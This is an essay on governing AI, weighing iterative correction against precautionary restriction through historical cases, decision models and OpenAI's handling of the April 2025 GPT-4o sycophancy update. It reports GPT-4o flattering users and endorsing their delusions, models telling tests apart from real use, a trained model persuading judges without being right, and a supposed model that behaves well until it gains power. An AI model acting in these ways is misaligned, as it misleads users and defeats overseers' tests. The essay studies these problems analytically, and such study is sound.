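# Lessons from past technologies for governing AI: precaution, iteration and the limits of learning from failure

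## Background: correction after failure and restriction before it

Technology governance consists of the laws, standards and habits by which governments, firms and professions decide how people may develop and use a technology. Much of it concerns technologies whose dangers nobody fully knows at the start. Governments have handled such technologies in three broad ways, and people now disagree about which suits artificial intelligence (AI).

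Iterative correction means allowing people to use a technology, watching for failures, and changing the design or the rules after each one. After a failure, liability law lets injured people sue for compensation, which gives makers a reason to prevent the next injury. Recalls bring faulty products back from their owners. Accident investigators look for the cause of a crash or an explosion and publish what they find, so that other operators can fix the same fault.

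Precautionary restriction means limiting or forbidding a technology before anyone has proved harm, because the possible harm is severe. A ban has no time limit, whereas a moratorium lasts for a fixed period or until some condition is met.

Staged permission means allowing use or development in widening steps, each conditional on evidence from the last. Licences and trials are the usual tools. A drug company, for example, must try a new medicine on a few volunteers and then on larger groups before it may sell it. A newer tool is the regulatory sandbox, in which a firm tests a product on real customers under a regulator's supervision, at limited scale and for a limited time, usually six months. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) reports that Britain's financial regulator popularised the term in 2016 and that 142 sandboxes were active worldwide by 2024.

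The three approaches overlap. A licence that no applicant can obtain is a ban in practice, and civil aviation combines certification before flight with investigation after crashes. The approaches differ most in who has to produce the evidence. Iterative correction keeps a technology in use until somebody shows that it does harm, while staged permission requires the developer to show at each step that the next one is safe enough.

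### False alarms and missed hazards

A regulator can make two kinds of error. It can restrict something that turns out to be safe enough, which is a false alarm, or permit something that turns out to do serious harm, which is a missed hazard. Statisticians call these type I and type II errors, and Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, describes them as a mistaken red light and a mistaken green light.

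Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose scientists can give each new technology a danger score. Harmful technologies score higher on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. The regulator picks a threshold and restricts everything above it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful technologies but also more harmless ones, and raising it does the opposite. Moving the threshold therefore can't reduce both errors at once, but better evidence can, because it reduces the overlap between the two groups.

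Kaivanto takes this model from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, and measures the quality of the evidence as d′ = (θ₁ − θ₀)/σ. Here θ₁ and θ₀ are the average scores of the harmful and the harmless group, and σ is the scatter within each. The cheapest rule in the long run is to restrict a technology when its score is at least R times as likely for a harmful technology as for a harmless one, where

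R = (probability of harmless ÷ probability of harmful) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed hazard)

and each cost is the extra cost of the error over the right decision. The table applies this rule to made-up cases in which a new technology is as likely to be harmful as harmless.

| Quality of evidence (d′) | Cost of a missed hazard, relative to a false alarm | Share of harmless technologies the regulator restricts | Share of harmful technologies the regulator permits |
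|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | equal | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | equal | 16% | 16% |
| 1 | ten times | 96% | 0.3% |
| 2 | ten times | 56% | 1.6% |

In the third row, the evidence is weak and missing a real hazard is much worse than raising a false alarm, so restricting nearly everything minimizes expected losses, whatever the studies show. Kaivanto calls this a red light. If a false alarm is much the worse error, the same calculation gives a green light. An amber zone lies between the two, where the regulator does best to wait and monitor.

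Advocates of restricting AI early often appeal to the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that lack of proof is no excuse for delaying protection. Their opponents appeal to an innovation principle, promoted by European industry groups since 2013, under which lawmakers should fully assess how a rule affects innovation. Kaivanto argues that the weak versions of the two are compatible, since a regulator who follows either has to consider both the harm from allowing a dangerous technology and the harm from restricting a beneficial one. The strong versions are incompatible because their supporters treat one of these harms as infinite, which rules out any trade-off.

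The losses that the model weighs depend on the particular restriction, so it makes little sense to ask whether precaution is justified without saying which restriction is proposed. If a restriction creates a danger of its own, for instance because people switch to a hazardous substitute, that danger counts against it. Permitting irreversible harm, meaning damage that nobody can undo or compensate, also removes the chance to decide later with better evidence. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this point in 1974 about building on wilderness, and Kaivanto counts that lost chance as part of the loss from a missed hazard.

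It is much less useful for getting an answer about AI. Kaivanto accepts that interest groups will dispute every number that goes into it. If people don't trust the science at all, d′ is effectively zero, and the slightest difference in how they weigh the two errors leads some to "lift all restrictions" and others to "shut it down". Kaivanto also concludes that sandboxes suit particular applications of AI but not general-purpose models, whose uses are too open-ended for anyone to list the consequences of error. The same difficulty seems to affect the calculation itself, since anyone who runs it for general-purpose AI, whether to argue for restrictions or against them, has to guess the main inputs.

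### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

Much of the evidence about a technology comes from using it, and by the time that evidence arrives, the technology may be hard to change. The simple version of the model leaves out this problem because it takes the evidence as given. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

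The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology becomes harder to control as its effects become easier to know. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that an early technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only as people build it into products, deploy it widely and fit it into social and economic life. The same process makes the technology slow and expensive to change, because firms invest in it and users come to depend on it.

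The bind is worse when a hazard has a long latency, meaning a long delay between exposure and the appearance of harm, because a technology can spread for years before anyone has a reason to object. A near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, eases the bind a little because it provides some of the knowledge without the damage.

Collingridge's own remedy was for societies to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, rather than to forbid things early. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can undo it fast. He would therefore have avoided technologies that cannot be developed in this way. Authors who invoke the dilemma often leave this part out. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that researchers cite the dilemma far more than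 they engage with his work. The omission matters here because the dilemma on its own sounds like an argument for early restriction, while Collingridge drew from it conditions for trial and error.

The AI version of this problem is the "evidence dilemma", which is central to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench ineffective or harmful rules if they act too early, but they may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned more bluntly that mitigation might be impossible if policymakers waited and capabilities then leapt suddenly. *The California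 Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adopted the 2025 wording as a starting point for state policy.

This is close to Collingridge's argument, with two differences. Early action may entrench the rule rather than the technology. Delay can still make change expensive, but serious harm may come first.

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why the evidence lags. The best systems improve from month to month, while major laws take years. Pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a system will behave once it is in use. Developers also know things outsiders do not, such as what data they trained on and which safety problems they encountered.

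A government can change the last of these, and Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) base their argument on this in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argue that setting too high a bar of proof leads to systematic neglect of some risks, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They propose that AI regulation should first aim to produce evidence, and they list 15 goals for doing so. In Kaivanto's terms, this is an attempt to raise d′ instead of arguing about the threshold. The proposal does not settle what to do while the evidence is still coming in.

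### How developers build and release AI models

General-purpose AI means models that can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and analysing images. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers make these models in steps that often overlap.

Developers first collect and filter very large amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they use this data to adjust billions or trillions of numbers inside the model, called parameters or "weights", until the model captures patterns in the data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with further examples and by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. They do not write the model's behaviour line by line and cannot fully predict it.

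Developers also test models alongside post-training. They run standard sets of problems, check for dangerous abilities such as help with cyberattacks, and hire "red teams" to make the model misbehave. Unlike boilers, models are increasingly able to distinguish a test from real use, so their good behaviour under test is weaker evidence than it looks.

A developer may deploy a model internally before outsiders have seen it. The public usually reaches the model through an app, or through an interface that lets other firms build it into their products. The developer can then watch how people use it and correct faults for everybody at once.

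That last power disappears when a developer releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public. Anyone can download the parameters, run the model privately and strip out its safeguards. The developer can issue a better version but cannot make anyone adopt it, and nobody can recall the copies. This seriously weakens iterative correction, though publication also lets many more researchers look for flaws.

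An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. It may browse the web, run programs or buy things. Because people direct it less, they have fewer chances to step in before a mistake has consequences.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. This can happen when the goal set in training is a poor substitute for the intended one. In one experiment, feedback on answers made models better at convincing human judges that they were right, but did not make them right more often. Misalignment can also happen when a model learns the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

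The tools of all three approaches have counterparts in AI. Incident reporting and liability are tools of iterative correction, although Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing liability law is suitable, because harms are hard to trace to a design choice and responsibility is spread over the developer, the firms that build on the model and the user. "Red lines", which rule out certain capabilities or uses altogether, are a form of precautionary restriction. Staged release to growing groups of users is a form of staged permission. "If-then commitments", in which a developer promises specified safeguards if a model reaches a specified level of danger, roughly fit that approach too.

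### What historical cases can and cannot show

Arguments about AI policy rely heavily on history, and the choice of precedent often decides the conclusion. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. Vermeer found no perfect analogue for AI among these precedents, and instead matched them to different kinds of AI. An international regime like the nuclear one may fit AI that could do grave and widespread harm, needs large resources and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. The looser model of the Internet may suit AI with minimal risks. For AI that is both dangerous and easy to obtain, Vermeer points to genetic engineering and advises caution about copying the governance of encryption.

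This is sensible, but choosing the right precedent requires knowing how dangerous AI is and how easily it spreads, and people disagree about both.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy say that AI is software rather than a physical material, that it has countless uses, and that private firms lead its development. Hatz accepts these differences but replies that much of the analogy's value does not depend on the two technologies being closely alike. Nuclear history provides concepts, such as deterrence, and cautionary examples of schemes that failed. It also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because statesmen once took equally bold ones seriously. Learning that a nuclear measure would not work for AI, and why, is also useful.

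The works in that review also acknowledge that history cannot be rerun with different choices, that there is often only one case to study, and that the surviving record may be biased. Vermeer's nuclear chapter is an example. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them. Rapid spread was therefore not inevitable, but the number alone is not enough to tell how much of the difference was due to the treaties.

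Vermeer chose technologies that influential people were already citing and that differed from one another. That is a reasonable way to examine a live debate, but the sample can't be used to calculate how often correction works. Writers also choose their cases knowing how they ended. Missed hazards are easier to notice than false alarms because they leave victims and court records. The harm from a false alarm is mostly that people never got the benefits of what was restricted. A count of famous cases will therefore probably make restriction look better than it was.

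The historical record is also biased in the opposite direction. If an earlier invention had destroyed the society that built it, no historians would have been left to record the failure. A long string of recoveries is therefore weak evidence that the next failure will be survivable, and it is weakest for the kind of harm that most worries advocates of restriction.

A historical case can refute a general claim, such as that failures always lead to better rules. It can also show how people noticed a failure, found its cause and fixed it, and what had to be true for each step to happen. Researchers can then check whether each condition holds for AI, even if the older technology has little else in common with it.

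## The argument for correcting as we go

The classic defence of iterative correction is *Searching for Safety* (1988), by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. Since the late 1950s, the US Congress had given federal agencies increasing power over hazards such as industrial chemicals and dangerous workplaces. Wildavsky believed that regulators and much of the public had come to expect "trial without error", in which nobody may try anything new until they can show that it will do no harm. He had used the phrase earlier in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter he wrote days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania. The accident had not changed his mind, because he thought it showed that risk is part of life.

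Wildavsky contrasted anticipation with resilience. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them, usually through a central authority that controls what people may try. Resilience means coping with dangers once they have appeared, and learning from them. Iterative correction is the main way to build resilience, but resilience also requires spare resources, such as money, knowledge and organisations that can adapt.

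### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

People discover many hazards only by using the technology that causes them. The sociologist James Short, who reviewed Wildavsky's book in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), lists among its principles that the same acts and objects bring both safety and harm. For example, a medicine that saves most patients may injure a few, and doctors may not learn which few until patients take it. A regulator who forbids the trial prevents those injuries, but also keeps patients from getting the cure and doctors from learning whom it injures. Wildavsky advised people to "sample the unknown in small doses" so that they stay in practice at handling surprises.

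Forecasts of harm also often identify the wrong danger. A safety margin can make up for misjudging the size of a danger, but not for overlooking it entirely. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, professors of technology governance at Oxford and Munich, write that when steam trains were new, the authorities worried mainly that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the boilers, which exploded. Precaution against the wrong hazard uses up money and attention needed for the real one.

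Restrictions can also cause deaths. Wildavsky wanted regulators to judge a technology by its net benefit, counting the people it would save as well as the people it would hurt. He also wanted them to count the health effects of the rules themselves, since expensive rules make people poorer and poorer people die younger. In *Risk and Safety*, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky cite Peter Huber's estimate that a 15 percent rise in income reduces a 45-year-old manufacturing worker's risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. If that is even roughly right, a costly rule against a small hazard can kill more people than it saves.

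Wealth also matters because people can redirect it. A barrier against one danger is useful only if that danger arrives, whereas money, energy, communications and skilled organisations help against dangers that nobody predicted. The essay *Carrying the Fire* recounts Wildavsky's comparison of two earthquakes. The Los Angeles earthquake of 1971 killed few people, while a slightly weaker one in Managua, Nicaragua, the next year killed far more. The example is imperfect, because building codes, which are a form of anticipation, probably deserve some of the credit for the low toll in Los Angeles.

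Finally, Wildavsky argued that a whole system stays stable only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. He called this the rule of sacrifice. If the state rescues every large firm, for instance, people can no longer learn from failures which methods have stopped working. In support, he cited the ecologist C. S. Holling, who observed that populations in harsh, changeable climates survived extremes better than populations in mild ones.

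Short accepted much of this but thought Wildavsky had gone too far. Wildavsky inferred from rising safety that the benefits of new technologies must outweigh their dangers. Short replied that much of the improvement came from scientists who detected hazards and from governments that monitored public health, often to prevent harm. He also objected that totals hide who gets hurt, and that a better average is little comfort to people harmed by others' errors. These objections mainly weaken the claim that free experiment made rich countries safe. They matter much less for the claims that using a technology reveals its hazards and that forecasters often fear the wrong ones, because neither claim depends on why people live longer.

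### When Wildavsky preferred anticipation

According to Short, Wildavsky preferred anticipation when people can predict what will happen and know what to do about it. If they have only one of the two, he still leaned towards resilience, because a confident remedy for a badly understood problem may do more harm than good. Wildavsky and Wildavsky write that, to act in advance, a regulator has to know what the harm would be, how likely it is, and which remedy would work without making things worse.

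Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) made a different exception in an earlier article, *The Prophylactic Presidency*. They imagined a society whose institutions were in such disrepute, or whose surroundings seemed so precarious, that the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, and wrote that it would need to anticipate the difficulties it could not recover from.

The two exceptions can conflict, because the 1988 test depends on how much people know and the 1978 test on how bad the harm would be. A danger that is poorly understood and impossible to recover from calls for resilience under the first and anticipation under the second. Many of the people who worry most about advanced AI believe it is this kind of danger, so neither side can rely on Wildavsky as much as his slogans suggest.

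### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, applied Wildavsky's reasoning to AI in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022). He calls the approach "permissionless innovation", meaning that the law should let people experiment with new technologies and business models unless there is a good reason to stop them. His main argument is based on the learning curve, in which a firm makes mistakes, improves its design, lowers its costs, sells a better product, and learns from that one in turn. A rule that forbids the early mistakes also prevents the later improvements. Thierer adds that nobody foresees every harm, so rules written in advance lead to missed hazards as well as false alarms.

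Thierer relies on remedies that apply after the fact, such as liability and recalls, but these work badly against harms that take years to appear. Short had observed that American injury law did little to deter companies from causing such injuries.

Like Wildavsky, Thierer makes exceptions. He would reserve the strictest controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic" or a direct threat to life and limb, and he includes autonomous weapons and perhaps some police profiling. If a harm needs to meet only one of these criteria, a merely possible catastrophe qualifies and the exception is broad. But Thierer also says that critics must prove their case by risk analysis, which would exclude most dangers that lack good evidence so far. He expected most failures of algorithms to be mundane, and he wrote this six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

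### AI as a normal technology

The most developed version of this argument as applied to AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society but left people in control.

They argue first that AI methods may improve quickly, but affect the world only after firms have built products from them, people have adopted the products, and organisations have changed how they work. Electric power barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around it. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working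 hours. Those figures are old by AI standards, but having a tool is still different from reorganising work around it.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. One of their examples is a tool made by the health records company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly been detecting cases that doctors had already found. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, which gives people time to correct a fault before it spreads. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety required each round of road testing to be only somewhat larger than the one before.

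Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, in nearly Wildavsky's sense. They want most defences placed where an attack would do damage. A model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email filter can catch the fraud whoever wrote it. They oppose "nonproliferation", meaning policies that keep powerful AI in few hands, because such policies fail all at once if someone leaks or steals a model. They also reject calculations like Kaivanto's for catastrophic AI risk, arguing that there is no set of similar past events from which to estimate the probabilities. They would start with measures that help under any forecast, including incident reporting, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers.

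One of their recommendations, encouraging the release of open-weight models, does depend on the forecast. Doing so spreads defensive tools and limits the power of large firms, but Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend doing it cautiously and being ready to change course.

*AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, makes the narrower point that nothing in the argument that AI is a normal technology counts against laws on harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

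The journalist Derek Thompson accepted the forecast of slow economic change but argued that cyberattacks and biological weapons justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They agreed that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change. Safety from misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

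Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software that searches automatically for security flaws. It has far outperformed unaided experts for years, and anybody can download it. Defenders gained more from it than attackers did, partly because they have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier shifts were painful, and that teenagers once brought down major shopping sites. They expect restrictions on AI to delay attackers by a few months at most, because open-weight models are so close behind the best closed ones. They would use those months to strengthen hospitals, schools and power grids, though they doubt that the US government is good at such work. The reply acknowledges a weak point in the original argument, which is that slow adoption doesn't create resilience to misuse, so somebody has to build it in time.

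### Rules that can change

Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser apply trial and error to the rules themselves. They wrote after the European Commission announced in autumn 2025 that it would revise the EU's AI Act before all of it had come into force. They thought both sides of the resulting quarrel were too sure they were right. They reject the advice to wait until the problems of AI are clear, which they compare to letting pollution run its course before cleaning up. They also reject the idea that lawmakers have only one chance. Governments can pass rules early, gather evidence on how they work, and amend them, provided regulators have the staff and legal powers to keep learning.

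This answers part of the evidence dilemma, because an early rule is much less dangerous if lawmakers can easily change it. It also distinguishes iterative correction from opposition to regulation. But governments seldom revise their rules, as Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser acknowledge. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte that found that 68 percent of US federal regulations had never changed and another 17 percent had changed only once.

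### Iterative deployment at OpenAI

OpenAI follows a policy of trial and error that it calls "iterative deployment". It releases a system, studies how people use it, and adjusts the safeguards and the next system accordingly.

OpenAI presented its early evidence in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). In June 2020 it began to let outside developers use its language model GPT-3 through an interface it controlled. It had prepared mainly for influence operations (covert propaganda campaigns). Over the next two years it stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing the model, often in ways it had not foreseen or had expected to be rare, such as advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of the model's output, because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand, but a pilot study showed that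 the limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules.

This is good evidence that forecasts can be wrong about what kind of misuse will occur. It doesn't show that propaganda was rare, since a company can count only the misuse it detects, and spam is easier to detect than a careful influence campaign.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI extended the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant AI systems generally smarter than humans. It argued that releasing a series of gradually stronger systems would reduce the number of situations in which society has "one shot to get it right", and would give people and governments time to adapt and write rules while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI said it would change its plans significantly if the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits, for example if deployment helped malicious users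 or sped up an unsafe race, but it did not specify how it would recognise that point.

*How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) ties the doctrine to a belief about progress. OpenAI wrote that if AGI comes as a sudden leap, today's systems can serve only as practice, and developers should treat them with more caution than they warrant. If progress is continuous, it argued, developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI cited its 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, an earlier language model, as an example of the first attitude. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting that history. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, which looks more like an early case of iterative deployment than an alternative to it.

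### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to ChatGPT in the spring of 2025 shows how the doctrine works in practice. ChatGPT then ran on the model GPT-4o and had 500 million weekly users. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In post-training, the company scores a model's answers with several "reward signals" for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with newer data and changes to the model's use of memory. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting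 sycophancy. Users' ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

The update then passed the company's checks. Its scores on standard sets of problems were generally good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI relied on the scores and the A/B results and released it.

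Later reporting describes a stronger warning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the team responsible for the model's tone found the new version too sycophantic and advised against releasing it, but managers approved it because users in the test came back more often. OpenAI says the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, people inside the company had noticed something wrong before the public did.

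The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched usage and complaints over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About five days passed between first release and full withdrawal. OpenAI could act that quickly because it ran the only copies of the model, whereas no carmaker could recall and repair 500 million cars in that time.

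It then changed its release process. Problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality can now block a release even when the test scores look good. The company added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to expert testers, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also said it would announce small updates and their known faults, after releasing this one with little explanation.

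In several respects this is iterative correction at its best. The safety tests had not looked for this kind of fault, users exposed it within days, and the company repaired both the model and the process. It is easy to overstate how much public use contributed, though, because testers had already felt uneasy about the model. The correction was also incomplete. The Decoder reports that the restored version, from March, was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, date some of the first warning signs to that month, when OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The April version's fault was blatant, while the milder fault in the March version had attracted much less attention. Restoring an old model also does not help users who have already acted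 on bad advice.

### What the argument assumes

Iterative correction works only if the failures are survivable. Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice lets parts of a system fail so that the whole can adapt, which assumes that the failures don't spread to the whole. Short pointed out that when the parts of a system are closely connected, a backup can fail together with the thing it backs up.

Someone also has to notice the failure and trace it to its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport in this respect and others to resemble social media. A crash is fairly easy to blame on a vehicle, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once, but researchers still disagree about how recommendation algorithms have affected the people who use them.

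Lessons from earlier systems also have to hold for later ones, as they largely have in airline safety. In a 2025 statement, OpenAI called insights from earlier models useful "but not definitive" for future ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on this assumption when they argue that a system that took orders too literally would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with major ones. A model that behaved well only until it had enough power would pass those early trials. They regard such deception as an engineering problem and argue that developers can detect it, partly with the help of AI.

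People with the power to correct a fault must also be willing to do it, even if they lose money or users as a result. Wildavsky relied mainly on markets to motivate them. Short replied that companies' short-term interests have often conflicted with safety, and that governments cut corners and conceal information too.

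## The argument for restriction before harm

The case for precautionary restriction draws on technologies for which these assumptions failed, such as asbestos, a standard example. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators often disregarded possible harms of this kind because nobody had proved that the substance caused the disease. By the time scientists established the link, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

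Fast-changing products make this worse. The OECD's *The PP and innovation* ("PP" stands for precautionary principle) cites the European Environment Agency's observation that by the time clear evidence of harm exists, makers have often modified the product and can again claim that it is safe. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so the problem is probably worse for AI than for asbestos.

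### The Rio and Wingspread versions

Germany adopted a forerunner of the precautionary principle in its environmental policy in the 1970s. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacks the principle in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), which reports that it had by then appeared in at least 14 international documents. Two versions of the principle dominate the debate.

In 1992, governments meeting in Rio de Janeiro adopted the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under Principle 15, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The principle rules out only this excuse for inaction. As Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, a government that takes no precautions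 complies fully as long as it doesn't give scientific uncertainty as its reason.

Six years later, 32 scientists, scholars, activists and others met at Wingspread, a conference venue in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger version. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) gives the full text. The statement covers any threat of harm to human health or the environment, and calls for precautions even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. It puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. It also requires an open and democratic decision process that examines the alternatives, including doing nothing.

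The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that supporters of placing the burden of proof on developers ask for proof of safety only up to some agreed standard. They are often misread as demanding absolute certainty, which nobody can provide. Whoever carries the burden also has the stronger reason to investigate, because the maker of a product that counts as safe until someone proves otherwise may prefer not to look for harm.

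In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson identified the structure that all precautionary principles share. As Turner and Hartzell summarise his analysis, each has a damage condition (what harm the activity might do), a knowledge condition (how much people must know about whether the activity causes that harm) and a remedy. Changing these parts produces very different rules. Rio's damage condition is demanding and its remedy is mild, while Wingspread's damage condition covers any harm and its remedy could be anything from a ban to more research.

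Manson's main target was a version he called the catastrophe principle, which demands a precaution whenever an activity could conceivably lead to catastrophe. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelievers might suffer forever. Critics of the wager reply that God might punish people who believe only to avoid that suffering. Similarly, the precaution itself might conceivably lead to catastrophe. A ban on AI, for instance, might prevent a discovery that would have stopped a pandemic.

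Requiring better evidence blocks this objection but creates what Turner and Hartzell call the threshold problem. The more evidence a principle requires before it applies, the less useful it is in the uncertain cases people wanted it for. They also complain that "precautionary measure" can mean abstaining from the activity, making harm less likely, limiting the damage, or arranging in advance to repair it. In AI, this could mean anything from never training a model to keeping a compensation fund for people harmed by one, so two people who both favour precaution may support very different measures.

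### Sunstein's objection and the replies

Sunstein objected to the strong form of the precautionary principle, which requires regulators to act against any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argued that this leads "in no direction at all", because regulation, inaction and every course in between create risks, so the strong principle forbids them all.

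He then argued that so many people find the principle helpful because they look at only some of the risks. People mind losses more than missed gains, and many believe that nature is benign and that danger comes mainly from human intervention. They also notice vivid hazards, neglect how unlikely some of them are, and overlook a regulation's other effects.

The OECD describes a thought experiment in which a regulator with modern scientific knowledge must decide whether to approve the first steam engine. The regulator might consider global warming an unacceptable risk, whatever the benefits. But refusal would have prevented the industrial growth that lifted much of humanity out of scarcity, and nobody in the early 1800s could have estimated the probability of either outcome.

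Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein attacked a principle hardly anyone holds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall found two hidden assumptions in Sunstein's objection. The first is that any risk, however small, triggers the principle, but most versions mention severe danger. The second is that acting and not acting are about equally risky, but in many historical cases they were not. Randall accepted that a precaution should not raise the overall level of threat.

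The philosopher Daniel Steel turned this answer into a procedure. A regulator first chooses a safety target and treats missing it as the harm to avoid. The regulator then looks for the weakest evidence requirement that passes a consistency test, under which the precautionary principle must not recommend against its own remedy. Among the precautions that pass, the regulator applies an efficiency test and chooses the least costly. Steel calls the two tests together proportionality.

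Suppose the goal is to avoid a global catastrophe and a bare possibility counts as enough evidence. A ban on AI then fails the consistency test, because the ban might also cause a catastrophe. The regulator has to raise the standard of evidence, perhaps to a plausible mechanism with some experimental support, until the rule justifies restricting AI without also ruling out the ban. Steel's method therefore leaves open whether to restrict AI, but it narrows the dispute to a more useful question, which is whether anyone can describe a route from restriction to catastrophe that is as credible as the route from AI to catastrophe.

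Sunstein also objected that weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as Rio's, are trivial because everyone already accepts them. Steel disagreed, arguing that if uncertainty must never be a reason for inaction, regulators can't rely on methods that need probabilities to give an answer, such as ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries support Steel's view.

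Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, later defended a narrower version of it for catastrophic harm, the kind at issue in the debate about advanced AI. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argued that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. He gave three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians put off precautions whose costs fall now and whose benefits arrive much later. And risk, where people can estimate the probabilities, differs from uncertainty, where they cannot.

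### Planning for the worst case

The simplest rule for deciding without probabilities is maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is best. It is far too cautious as a general rule. If one option yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another yields 15 or 5, maximin selects the first because 6 is more than 5. That choice would be absurd if the second option were 99 percent likely to yield 15.

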